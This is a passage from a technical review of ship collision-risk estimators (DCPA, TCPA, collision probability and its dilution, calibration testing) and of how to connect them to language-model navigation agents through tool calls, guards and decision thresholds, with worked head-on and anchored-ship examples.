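On roads, engineers more often use time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car doing 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind one doing 20, has a time to collision of four seconds. This works because lanes let engineers ignore most differences in sideways position. Time to collision is a good guide to when a driver must brake, but it misses some obvious dangers. For example, it is infinite for two cars five metres apart at the same motorway speed. The measure is less useful at sea, where there are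 seldom lanes and ships may need to avoid near misses as well as collisions.

A ship domain is an area around a ship that other vessels should stay out of. It usually extends further ahead than astern. DCPA is the same for a target passing 300 metres ahead as for one passing 300 metres astern, although most officers would much prefer the second. A domain can also allow for a ship's size. Radars measure distance from a single reference point on own ship, but the tanker that Ma and colleagues simulate is 304.8 metres long. Two such tankers crossing at right angles could collide with their midpoints 150 metres apart. Domains therefore suit large ships and narrow channels best. However, somebody has to choose the shape and size, and a domain that suits the open sea would set off constant alarms in a harbour.

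Combined risk indices merge several quantities into one score, which helps when a program has to rank many targets. The index in *AIS-LLM* (2025), a system that predicts ships' movements, is a weighted combination of DCPA, TCPA, relative bearing and speed ratio. The score has no physical meaning, and depending on the weights, a long TCPA can offset a dangerously small DCPA. The researchers simulated encounters from recorded traffic, calculated the "correct" index with established formulas, and trained the model to reproduce it. A small error therefore shows that the model imitates the formulas well, but not that ships with high scores are more likely to collide. An agent that can call an estimator could run the formulas instead, and it should receive the DCPA and TCPA alongside the score.

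None of these measures includes an estimate of its own error. The IMO standard allows an error of two degrees in a tracked target's measured bearing. At the range in the head-on example, that is 95 metres sideways, so the true DCPA could be anywhere from about 70 to 260 metres even if the velocities were known exactly. A collision probability takes such errors into account.

The method comes from satellite operators, and *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The program adds the position uncertainties of the two objects, projects the total onto the plane perpendicular to their relative motion, and calculates how much of the resulting probability falls inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two objects' radii.

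A circle is a poor fit for long, thin objects. *MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) speeds up the calculation for cars by giving each one a single circle, which slides along the car's centre line to the point nearest the other car. The circles don't cover the whole car, so the method can underestimate the risk. With headings uncertain by 0.5 radians (29 degrees), the potential error in one test reached 49.6%. The paper offers a safety margin that reduces the maximum error to 0.3%, but its formula gives a margin of about 41 metres at 0.5 radians, which is too large for any road. At 0.05 radians the margin is under four centimetres. Measuring the heading well helps more than adding a margin. Ships are longer and thinner than cars, so a circle fits them even less well.

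### How poor data can look reassuring

Collision probability has a stranger weakness. Suppose the best estimate is that two objects will miss each other by a distance *d*, that they collide if their centres come within *R*, and that the position error is the same in every direction, with standard deviation *σ*. If *R* is small compared with *σ*, the approximation that Ferrara and colleagues use becomes

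probability ≈ (*R*² / 2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

With a miss distance of 200 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres, it gives these results:

| Position error (metres) | Collision probability (chances in a million) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7 |
| 100 | 677 |
| 141 | 920 |
| 500 | 185 |
| 1,000 | 49 |
| 5,000 | 2 |

Good data give a low probability because they show that the objects will miss. As the error grows, a collision becomes harder to rule out, and the probability rises to about 9 in 10,000 at 141 metres. It then falls to about 5 in 100,000 at 1,000 metres, because the same total probability is spread over a much larger area and very little of it falls within a 10-metre circle. With an error of five kilometres, the operator knows almost nothing, yet the satellite looks safer than with an error of 50 metres. Satellite analysts call this probability dilution.

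A large error in the estimated positions can disable an alarm completely. With an error of 1,000 metres, the calculated probability of collision would be only 5 in 100,000 even if the estimate put the two objects on a direct collision course, so an alarm set at 1 in 10,000 could never sound.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) calls the effect paradoxical, since worse data ought to mean less confidence in the satellite's safety. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) disagree in *Space Oddity?*. They argue that two objects on fixed paths either will collide or won't, so the true probability is one or zero. The calculated figure is only an estimate, which naturally changes with the quality of the data. But they don't defend the figure as a guide to action. Random error tends to make the measured miss distance larger than the true one, which biases the calculated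 probability downwards. In one of their simulations, the calculation gave about 1 in 1,000 using the true position, but less than 1 in 10,000 about a quarter of the time using noisy measurements of that position. They recommend instead estimating the miss distance, with a confidence interval, and testing whether it exceeds a safety threshold.

For an alarm, a confidence interval for the miss distance is better than a collision probability. A small probability is defensible as betting odds, because a random pass within a few kilometres will rarely hit a 10-metre circle. But it can mean either that the data indicate a miss or that they are too poor to indicate anything, and these cases call for opposite responses. The interval distinguishes them because poor data make it wide. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) similarly concludes that no single probability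 threshold detects impending collisions with consistent reliability. The collision regulations support the same approach, since Rule 7 treats doubt as risk.

Dilution is milder at sea than in orbit. Ships move on a surface, so a target can miss only to one side or the other, and at large errors the probability falls in inverse proportion to the error instead of its square. In the head-on example, the DCPA is 166 metres. If the ships collide whenever their centres pass within 100 metres, the probability of collision is about 9% with an error of 50 metres, 29% with 150 metres and 8% with 1,000 metres. An 8% probability would exceed any sensible threshold, but a program that ranked targets by probability would still put the badly tracked ship below the well-tracked one.

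Another way to avoid dilution is to set a limit on the error and guard against the worst case within it. In *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) enlarge the target by the possible error in its position, so worse data always mean a larger danger zone. However, guarding against the worst case produces false alarms. When Dietrich and colleagues applied a worst-case method to their five encounters, it flagged at least 99.9% of the sampled cases in each, including one encounter in which fewer than 2% of the samples led to a collision.

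### Testing an estimator

The error in a DCPA estimate can be measured in metres, but a single encounter can't show that a collision probability of 1% was wrong. Probability estimates need to be checked for calibration instead, which means that about 1% of all the encounters given a 1% risk should end in a collision.

In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a robot crossing a corridor full of pedestrians. They deliberately made the robot's estimates of its own position and of the pedestrians' movements too confident or not confident enough. With both too confident, in the densest crowd, the robot predicted an average collision risk of 0.09% per time step but was in collision 4.82% of the time, more than fifty times as often as predicted.

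Serfling and colleagues also found what looks like dilution. When only the pedestrian predictions overstated their uncertainty, the robot reached its goal in 95.41% of runs, with a predicted risk of 1.59%. When the robot's estimate of its own position overstated its uncertainty as well, the predicted risk fell to 0.76%, the robot sped up, and its success rate fell to 67.33%. They attribute this drop in success to dilution, which is plausible, but the setting they changed also affects how the robot estimates its position, so poorer navigation may explain part of it. Still, the result is a reason not to overstate every uncertainty as a precaution.

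The usual summary of calibration is the Brier score, the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The overconfident robot's score of 0.0472 is low, but slightly worse than the 0.0459 that a program would get by ignoring its sensors and predicting 4.82% every time. Collisions between ships are far rarer, so a program that always predicted zero would have a nearly perfect Brier score. A tester should compare the score with that of a constant prediction and also report the log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The overconfident robot's log loss was 1.04, against about 0.19 for the constant prediction.

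Small probabilities take a lot of data to check. Kern and Birkner compared their method with 10,000 random samples per case, which would contain an average of 0.5 collisions at a true risk of 5 in 100,000. For ships, it is more practical to test the probability of passing within, say, a quarter of a nautical mile, which happens often enough to count. The error estimates need checking too. If the estimator gives 95% intervals for the DCPA, about 95% of the actual closest distances in recorded traffic should fall inside them, provided that neither ship manoeuvred.

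Once the estimator controls an alarm, the tester should count missed alarms and false alarms separately. Suppose 20 of 10,000 encounters are dangerous. An alarm that catches 95% of these and goes off in only 2% of the safe encounters will sound 219 times, and 200 of those will be false. A crew that finds about 11 in 12 alarms to be false will soon start ignoring them. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 98% would leave out both this problem and the one dangerous encounter that the alarm missed. Setting the alarm's threshold is a separate decision, but the tester needs both counts to make it well.

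Average traffic won't reveal how the estimator behaves when its assumptions fail, so the tester has to create those cases.

The IMO standard requires a radar to show the trend of a target's motion within one minute and predict the motion within three. According to the standard, accuracy may drop significantly while either ship manoeuvres. In three minutes, the ships in the head-on example close by 870 metres, nearly a third of the distance between them. The standard calls for tests with simulated targets, and IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2013) specifies the test methods and required results. A tester can test an estimator the same way, by making a simulated target turn and timing how long the estimator takes to correct the DCPA. Choosing the turns by hand will miss some bad ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical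 Systems* trains a program to steer several target ships into collisions with own ship, and penalises abrupt course changes that no real ship would make.

Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), usually accurate to about 10 metres. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* notes that crews can switch AIS off and that some signals are false. The dangerous failure is a frozen position, because the formulas keep producing believable numbers from it. A position that is one minute old puts a 5.2-knot target 160 metres from its true position. In a head-on encounter this mostly shifts the time to closest approach (TCPA), but in a crossing much of the error goes into the distance at closest approach (DCPA). IMO requires radars to raise an alarm when they lose a tracked target or a sensor fails, to mark missing AIS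 data as missing, and not to use data flagged as invalid. An estimator that feeds a language model should meet the same requirements. The tester should cut, freeze and corrupt each input in turn, and record a failure whenever the estimator still returns an ordinary-looking DCPA.

**Shallow water.** Depth doesn't appear in the formulas, so an estimator will return the same DCPA in deep ocean and beside a sandbank. A ship in shallow water has less clearance under its keel and sinks lower as it moves, an effect called squat. A turn that avoids a collision can therefore put the ship aground. Patil and colleagues cover each shallow area on the chart with circles and treat them as stationary obstacles, so the closest-approach formulas work unchanged with the target's velocity set to zero. But circles fit a ragged coastline badly and block some water that is deep enough. The tester should therefore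 include channels where the only safe route runs close to the shallows, and check that the estimator accounts for the bank without treating the channel as blocked.

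## Connecting the estimator to the language model

A designer can make calls to the estimator optional for the language model, require them, or supply the estimator's results automatically on every cycle. Each arrangement allows different mistakes.

### How tool calls extend what a model can do

A language model on its own can only write text. Let *L* be the set of texts it could write at a given step, and let *A* be the set of calls it could make to outside programs if given tools. An agent with tools chooses each action from its extended action space, *L* ∪ *A*.

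Every move adds to the agent's context, the record that the model reads before its next move. If the model writes a thought, which is reasoning that triggers no external action, the context grows from *c*ₜ to (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is the thought. If *a*ₜ is instead a call to a program, the surrounding software runs the program and also adds the result, called the observation *o*ₜ₊₁, so the context becomes (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁).

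This way of describing an agent comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The name is short for "reasoning and acting", and the method alternates thoughts with actions. In one experiment, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. None of the paper's tools were for calculation. Ma and colleagues adopted the method for Navigation-GPT. In the head-on encounter from their training data, one cycle with a closest-approach tool would run as follows.

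1. **Thought.** The model notes that a target is almost dead ahead on a nearly opposite course, and that it needs the DCPA and TCPA before it can judge the risk.
2. **Call.** It writes the tool's name and one argument, the target's track number. The software fetches both ships' positions and velocities from the sensors and runs the estimator.
3. **Observation.** The software adds the result to the context: range 1.47 nautical miles, DCPA 0.09 nautical miles, TCPA 9.4 minutes, data valid.
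4. **Decision.** The model concludes that a risk of collision exists, that Rule 14 applies and that own ship should turn to starboard.

The model can call the estimator again before making a decision. If it tests a course of 294 degrees, the estimator returns a DCPA of 0.37 nautical miles, assuming that own ship turns at once and keeps its speed.

With the extension, the model can still write that the DCPA is half a mile without calling a tool, and an officer who reads only the final advice can't tell whether the figure was calculated. Old observations also stay in the context, so an agent that checks ten targets once a minute collects 100 sets of figures in ten minutes, nearly all of them out of date.

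The original experiments already showed a trade-off. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and no extra training. ReAct scored 60.9% on a test of checking factual claims, against 56.3% for reasoning without lookups. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, it scored 27.4%, against 29.4% without lookups. They then checked a sample of answers to those questions by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without lookups and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and calls in a loop, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% without lookups. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

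ReAct gave the best results when combined with the model's own reasoning. If ReAct hadn't answered within five or seven steps, the model reasoned without tools and took a majority vote of its answers. That is sensible for a quiz, but on a ship the model would be doing the arithmetic that the estimator was supposed to handle. An agent that can't reach an answer within its step limit should alert the officer instead.

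*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the usual explanation of why the method works. It attributes the gains to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affect performance. Developers now train models to call tools, which should make them less dependent on examples. But a designer whose instructions include a worked example of a head-on encounter still shouldn't treat success in head-on tests as evidence that the agent can handle fishing nets.

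### Why tools help, in theory

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, aim to prove that a model with a code interpreter can solve problems that the same model can't solve in text. Neither of their two arguments applies very directly to a DCPA.

One argument is based on a problem whose solution depends on the output of a random oracle, a black box that returns an arbitrary but fixed string of *m* bits for each input. A model that can call the oracle always gets the string, while a text-only model has to guess and succeeds with probability 2^−*m*, or about one in a million for 20 bits. For a large enough *m*, the text-only model's chance of answering correctly therefore falls below any chosen threshold, while the other model's stays above it. The argument is sound, but a DCPA isn't arbitrary, and a model can work it out from the positions and velocities.

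The other argument concerns length. A program that checks ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens to write, while a model that checks them in prose needs tens of millions. Suppose the model has a fixed token budget, which has to cover the instructions, its own text, and everything that goes into and out of the tool. Then for any budget, some size of problem is too long to work through in text but still fits as a program. (The printed theorem fixes the problem size before the budget, but the proof needs the opposite order.)

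The proofs assume that the underlying model is the same with and without the tool, that the tool always returns the same output for the same input, and that the program doesn't get longer as the problem grows. An appendix gives an informal argument that the second assumption is unnecessary. The length argument also assumes that the model has some chance of writing the right program.

Lin and Xu trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, one with Python and one without. On 512 hard competition problems, the version with Python solved 82.0% at least once in 256 attempts, and the text-only version solved 68.4%. The version with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only version did not, and missed nine that the text-only version solved.

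The calculation for one target takes about 12 steps whatever the traffic, so it doesn't grow in the way the length argument requires. A limit on exact steps is more relevant. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested 12 models on tasks where a single wrong step spoils the answer, such as keeping track of items as they change places. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. They argue that the error rate per step rises as the working gets longer, so that the chance of *m* correct steps is at most

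exp(−*mε* − *gm*(*m* + 1)/2)

where *ε* is the starting error rate and *g* is the increase per step. The values that fit GPT-4o are about 2% and 0.1 percentage points. They give 73% for the 12 steps of one target and 9% for the 52 steps of five. The second figure is too gloomy for a ship, because the calculation for one target doesn't depend on the answer for another. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Guo and colleagues themselves place most arithmetic word problems well inside the limit.

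Newer benchmarks also suggest that tools matter most when problems are long. In *ToolMATH* (2026), having the right tool made a much larger difference on hard problems with many steps than on the main set, where models could often manage without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that agents working with images and text mostly solved the same problems with or without tools, apart from gains on a few benchmarks. In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), access to tools raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

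A strong model with room to write out its working could therefore often calculate a single DCPA correctly without an estimator. The estimator is still useful, mainly because it gives the same output for the same input and engineers can test it before the ship sails.

### What the theory leaves out about safety

Lin and Xu's theorems are about what a model can do, but a ship's crew needs to know how it will perform. On the 512 competition problems, the version with Python solved 82.0% given 256 attempts but only 51.3% on a single attempt, which is all an officer gets.

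The proofs also depend on the model being free not to use the tool, a freedom that a designer may want to remove. Lin and Xu rely on it to show that the tool never shrinks the set of solvable problems. Their results show that models do sometimes answer without code, as in four of 16 answers to one hard problem.

Finally, the theorems count only routes to a correct answer, but a tool also opens new routes to wrong ones. With a tool, the model can give a precise DCPA for the wrong ship, which it could hardly have produced by itself. The appendix on unreliable tools has the same gap. It argues that varying outputs still expand what a model can reach, but a failed sensor's outputs can also do this by adding wrong answers.

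### Fixed estimator or model-written code

A designer can give the model a ready-made estimator or let it write its own program each time. The argument for model-written code is that it can handle a wider range of problems. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) summarises earlier work in which running code made models more reliable on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. Lin and Xu also saw their model use code to test guesses and search through possibilities, and it kept an advantage of about nine percentage points even on abstract problems poorly suited to computation. At sea, a model that can write code could calculate when own ship, slowed to three knots, would clear three targets and a fishing net, even if nobody had provided a tool for that.

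The drawback is that every call runs an untested program. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that code that runs but contains a logical flaw can reduce performance, whereas code that crashes sometimes helps, because the model has to reconsider. A DCPA program that measures angles from the wrong axis is the harmful kind, because it runs without crashing. Geometry also gained the least of the four problem types tested, although competition geometry has little in common with closest-approach formulas.

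A fixed estimator is clearly better for the DCPA and TCPA, since the formulas never change. Model-written code makes more sense for planning questions where somebody has time to check the program.

### Optional calls, compulsory calls or figures in every prompt

With optional calls, the model decides when to run a calculation. This saves time in open water and lets the model check possible courses before choosing one. However, the model may skip a calculation it needs.

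Training can make a model skip the tool less often. Lin and Xu first added a bonus for early code to the training reward. Their method scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so when every answer in a group was correct, the reward for correctness cancelled out and only the bonus remained. About half of the correct answers then counted as bad because their code came later than average, and training became unstable. Adding a capped bonus after the relative scoring solved this. On the earlier hard problem, all 16 answers now used code, and the median number of calls rose from two to 13. Overall accuracy on that test hardly changed. The use of code in all 16 answers is encouraging, but a model that skips the tool up to 17% of the time could plausibly produce the same result.

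A system can require the model to call the estimator before acting, rather than rely on it to do so. A separate program, called a guard, can check each proposed action and block any manoeuvre unless the context contains a recent estimator result for every tracked target. The model may still query the wrong ship or misinterpret the result, and each call takes time.

Putting the figures in every prompt, as CORALL does, prevents skipped calculations and bad inputs, but it also prevents follow-up queries to the estimator. It is probably safest to put current figures for all targets in every prompt and keep optional calls for trial courses. A skipped call would then leave the model with one fewer alternative to consider, but would not hide a threat.

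### Navigation-GPT and CORALL

Navigation-GPT relies on tool calls. Qwen2-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, controls the system, and a separate module turns sensor data into standard sentences about each ship's position, course and speed. Ma and colleagues describe the system's five tools as hard-coded, although two of them rely on a language model.

For the manoeuvre, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each original table of weights, *W*, unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, to give *W* + *BA*. At their chosen rank of 8, a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights needs 64,000 trained numbers instead of 16 million. They used 5,000 labelled encounters to teach the encounter types and 150,000 three-ship scenes to teach decisions. The large model then checks the small model's output and can override it.

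Using a language model to name the type of encounter is hard to justify. Ma and colleagues defined their four types by the target's relative bearing and heading, so a few lines of ordinary code could apply the same definitions without error.

CORALL instead puts the risk figures in the prompt, along with recent history and the current manoeuvre. It doesn't extend the action space, because its model, GPT-4.1 Nano, makes no tool calls. The model may reply with at most 50 tokens, and the steering software uses only the model's choice of port, starboard or stand on.

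| Possible error | Navigation-GPT | CORALL |
|---|---|---|
| Model makes an arithmetic slip in the DCPA or TCPA | Ruled out if it calls the tool and uses the result | Ruled out |
| Model skips the calculation | Possible | Ruled out |
| Model enters the wrong ship or unit | Possible wherever it fills in the inputs | Ruled out |
| Designer mislabels a figure | Possible | Possible, and repeated on every cycle |
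| Model picks the wrong type of encounter or rule | Possible | Possible |
| Model misreads a correct figure | Possible | Possible |
| Model chooses an absurd heading | Possible | Ruled out, since software sets the size of the turn |
| Model lacks information it needs | It can make another call, within the five tools | It has no way to ask |

A language model can misread the description it is given. When Ma and colleagues connected their tools to a version of DeepSeek-R1, the description placed one ship to port, but the model reasoned as if it were to starboard.

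CORALL's short list of actions also limits what its model can recommend. When fishing nets blocked the usual starboard turn, Navigation-GPT advised slowing down or stopping, neither of which CORALL's model can suggest. CORALL's arrangement is safer for routine encounters because it eliminates several errors, but Navigation-GPT's is better suited to the unusual cases that are the main argument for using a language model.

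### Why the numbers need labels

A correct number can still mislead if its meaning is unclear. Agyei and colleagues print one of CORALL's prompts from a head-on test, which gives a risk of 0.71, a TCPA of −9.24 seconds, a DCPA of 0.26 nautical miles, a range of 0.33 nautical miles and a relative bearing of 180.0 degrees. The model replied that this was a head-on encounter with critical risk and own ship should turn to starboard.

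Taken at face value, the bearing and the negative TCPA mean that the ship is directly astern and moving away. The formula for the risk score ignores the minus sign, so a ship that passed nine seconds ago scores the same as one that is nine seconds away, other things being equal.

The angle is probably the difference between the two ships' courses, which is 180 degrees when they point in opposite directions. *Large Language Model-based Decision-making for COLREGs* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system and calls the angle "relative heading". In one of its examples, the target is to starboard and the angle is −150 degrees. That makes sense for a difference in courses, but a bearing of −150 degrees would be to port. However, the paper's classification rule treats angles between −6 and 6 degrees as head-on, which makes sense only for a bearing.

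The prompt's figures are also inconsistent with each other. The right-angled-triangle check implies a relative speed of about 79 knots, but the speeds of the two simulated ships add up to only 35 knots. Agyei and colleagues say that CORALL expresses time in minutes, but the prompt uses seconds. Labelling the unit, defining the angle and flagging ships that have already passed would have exposed most of these problems before the prompt reached the model.

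### A sample tool specification

The specification below is for a fixed estimator named `closest_approach`. The model supplies only a track number and, to test a manoeuvre, a trial course or speed. The software takes everything else from the sensors, so the model can't mistype a position. The numerical limits are examples, and a designer would have to set them for the ship and its equipment.

| Field | Unit and reference frame | Permitted values |
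|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | |
| `target_id` | Track number on own ship's radar | A target that the radar is tracking now |
| `trial_course_deg_true` | Own ship's course, in degrees clockwise from true north | 0 to 359.9, or empty for the present course |
| `trial_speed_kn` | Own ship's speed over the ground, in knots | 0 to the ship's maximum, or empty for the present speed |
| **Outputs** | | |
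| `status` | None | OK, DEGRADED, PASSED, PARALLEL or REFUSED, with a reason |
| `range_nmi` | Present distance between the ships, in nautical miles | 0 to 24 |
| `bearing_deg_relative` | Direction of the target, in degrees clockwise from own ship's bow | 0 to 359.9 |
| `dcpa_nmi`, `dcpa_low_nmi`, `dcpa_high_nmi` | Best estimate and 95% interval, in nautical miles | 0 or more |
| `tcpa_min` | Minutes after `measured_at`; negative if the closest approach is over | −60 to 600, or empty |
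| `measured_at` | Time of the sensor readings, in UTC | Within the last 10 seconds |
| `valid_for_s` | Seconds until the model must ask again | 1 to 60 |

The estimator returns REFUSED in any of these cases:

- The radar has tracked the target for less than three minutes.
- The latest position is more than 10 seconds old, or has not changed although the reported speed is above zero.
- The radar and the target's broadcast position disagree by more than 0.1 nautical miles.
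- An input is missing, outside its permitted range or in a field that the specification doesn't list.

A refusal leaves every numerical output empty. It must never contain zeros, because a DCPA of zero means the ships are on course to collide and a TCPA of zero means the closest approach is happening now. The reason given for the refusal should include a warning that the risk of collision is unknown and that Rule 7 therefore requires the ship to assume the risk exists.

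The PARALLEL status covers ships with almost identical velocities. To avoid dividing by zero, CORALL treats any relative speed below 0.1 knots as 0.1 knots, which can produce an ordinary-looking TCPA of several hours. Returning PARALLEL with an empty TCPA is clearer.

Radar tracking becomes less accurate when either ship turns. The estimator should then return a DCPA with a wider interval and the status DEGRADED rather than refuse, because this is when the officer most needs an estimate. Results for every trial course should also be marked DEGRADED, because the formulas assume that the ship turns instantly, and a 300-metre tanker takes minutes.

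## Turning a risk figure into a manoeuvre

Even a correct DCPA and TCPA do not determine what own ship should do. Turning these figures into a rudder command takes seven steps, and ordinary software can do most of them.

1. Compare each target's DCPA and TCPA with set limits. With limits of 0.3 nautical miles and 15 minutes, the target in the head-on example (0.09 nautical miles, 9.4 minutes) counts as a threat.
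2. Rank the threats by how soon each will come within the safety distance. A badly tracked target belongs near the top, because Rule 7 treats doubt as risk.
3. Work out which rule applies to each threat, and whether own ship must keep clear or hold its course.
4. Propose a manoeuvre. In the head-on example this was a turn to 294 degrees.
5. Run the estimator again on the proposed course, for every target in range and not only for the threats.
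6. Carry out the manoeuvre, after an officer approves it if the system only gives advice.
7. Keep recalculating until the target is past and clear, and start again if it does something unexpected.

The third step also contains a threshold. Patil and colleagues point out that the COLREGs give no angle for a head-on encounter, and that programmers have used both 5 and 15 degrees. The target in the example is 4.6 degrees to port of own ship's bow. A program with a five-degree limit will classify the encounter as head-on and turn to starboard. If a radar error of half a degree puts the bearing outside that limit, the program will classify the encounter as a crossing with the target to port, in which own ship must hold its course. Under Rule 14, a ship in any doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on, so the program should treat bearings within a band on either side of its limit as doubtful.

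### Checking the proposed turn

Suppose a third ship lies at anchor 1,500 metres from own ship, on a compass bearing of 295 degrees. On its present course, own ship would pass 0.35 nautical miles from it, so the anchored ship is no threat and the first four steps do not include it.

| Own ship's course (degrees) | Passing distance from the oncoming ship (nautical miles) | Passing distance from the anchored ship (nautical miles) |
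|---|---|---|
| 269.6 (present course) | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 294 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The turn to 294 degrees follows Rule 14 and is based on correct figures, but it would take own ship within 26 metres of the anchored ship's position. The second run of the estimator shows this, and it also shows that a slightly different turn would not fix the problem, because every course between 273 and 317 degrees passes too close to the anchored ship. A turn to 320 degrees clears both ships.

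The language model that proposes a manoeuvre should not also be the one to check it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Only 40 of its first 100 plans were valid, but 88 were valid after a conventional program checked them and returned the errors for revision. When GPT-4 checked the plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Newer models would probably do better, but a model that has confused port with starboard in its proposal can easily repeat the mistake in its review.

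Another reason to run the estimator again is that the traffic has moved. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's thinking time as a delay, because the answer describes the situation when the model started. It treats a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps using the last setting. At sea, that setting is an old course, which may now lead into another ship. Each approved course should therefore expire after a set time, and a conventional controller should take over if no new course has arrived by then.

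### Choosing the thresholds

Any limit trades missed dangers against needless manoeuvres. Suppose passing within 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) is unsafe and errors in the estimated DCPA are normally distributed. The table gives the chance of missing the danger from a ship that will pass at 500 metres, and the chance of manoeuvring needlessly for one that will pass at 650 metres.

| Alarm limit (metres) | Standard deviation of the error (metres) | Chance of missing the unsafe ship | Chance of turning for the safe ship |
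|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 95 | 28% | 16% |
| 690 | 95 | 2% | 66% |
| 600 | 47.5 | 2% | 15% |

Raising the limit to 690 metres nearly eliminates missed dangers but makes own ship turn for two out of three ships that would have passed safely. Halving the measurement error allows a limit that misses just as few dangers without the extra turns. A designer who is unhappy with both error rates should consider improving the sensors before adjusting the limit again.

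Needless turns waste fuel, can break Rule 17, and can bring own ship close to another vessel, as the case of the anchored ship shows. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) concede in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a sufficiently cautious safety layer could qualify for its certificate by blocking every action.

Where the estimator gives a believable collision probability, the costs determine the threshold for turning. If a needless turn costs *C* and a collision costs *L*, turning is worthwhile when the probability exceeds *C*/*L*. With $500 for the turn and $50 million for the collision, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. The shipping company pays for the fuel, but its crew and the people on the other ship bear most of the danger, so the company shouldn't choose these figures alone. It would be better for a regulator or classification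 society to set a minimum standard, and for the ship's master to be able to tighten it in fog or heavy traffic.

The language model shouldn't be able to change the limit, because if it could, it could make any manoeuvre pass. Samani and Atkeson describe systems that give a model more freedom after a run of successes. When a limit protects safety, they recommend basing any decision to loosen it on offline tests or validated simulation, not on results from operation.

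With a single limit of 0.3 nautical miles, a program will also keep starting and cancelling the same turn if the DCPA wavers between 0.29 and 0.31, making the series of small changes that should be avoided under Rule 8. The usual fix is to start a manoeuvre when the DCPA falls below 0.3 and end it only when the DCPA rises above a higher limit, such as 0.4.

### The time budget

Ships keep moving while a language model computes a decision, so the distance lost is the closing speed multiplied by the decision time. Decision times in ship experiments have included 15 and 58 seconds.

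| Encounter | Closing speed (knots) | Distance closed in 15 seconds | Distance closed in 58 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head-on example | 9.4 | 73 m | 280 m |
| The two ships in CORALL's head-on test | 35 | 270 m | 1,044 m |
| Two light aircraft at 100 knots each | 200 | 1.5 km | 6.0 km |
| Two airliners at 450 knots each | 900 | 6.9 km | 26.9 km |

In the head-on example, neither delay brings own ship much closer to the oncoming ship. If own ship turns to 294 degrees after 58 seconds instead of at once, it passes at 624 metres instead of 677. The same delay matters more for avoiding the anchored ship. An immediate turn to 320 degrees clears it by 634 metres, but the clearance shrinks by about 1.7 metres for every second of waiting and falls below the 556-metre limit after 47 seconds. A system that takes 58 seconds would therefore recommend a turn that had become unsafe during the calculation.

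A system that takes 15 seconds leaves 32 seconds for the officer to act and the rudder to take effect, which may not be enough. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on highly automated inland vessels which suggests that people need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simple situations. Survey answers suggest that taking control of a merchant ship takes minutes. A large ship then needs several more minutes to turn.

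The remedy is to give the estimator a starting time for each trial course, so that it can project every ship's position to the moment the turn will begin. With a 58-second delay, it would reject 320 degrees and accept 325, which clears the anchored ship by 647 metres.

This isn't enough for the airliners. Under radar control they commonly stay five nautical miles apart at cruising height, but two flying head-on would close 3.75 nautical miles in 15 seconds and 14.5 in 58. A language model could help to plan their routes well ahead, but something much faster has to handle last-minute avoidance. Du and Chan recommend the same division of work for control systems generally, with the model adjusting goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller with proven properties steers continuously.

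### What guards can guarantee

The simplest guard is a rule-based override, such as "reject any course with a DCPA below 0.2 nautical miles". It is easy to test and explain, and it will reject every such course as long as the DCPA estimate is right. It does not cover dangers that nobody wrote a rule for.

A safety filter changes the action instead of rejecting it. The designer defines a safe set, which is the set of all situations that count as safe, with a function *h* that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. In a common version, the control barrier function, the filter solves this problem many times a second:

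choose *u* to minimise |*u* − *u*₀|², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *u*₀ is the proposed action, *u* is the action the ship will take, and *α* is a positive constant. The condition lets the ship approach the edge of the safe set, but more slowly the nearer it gets. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

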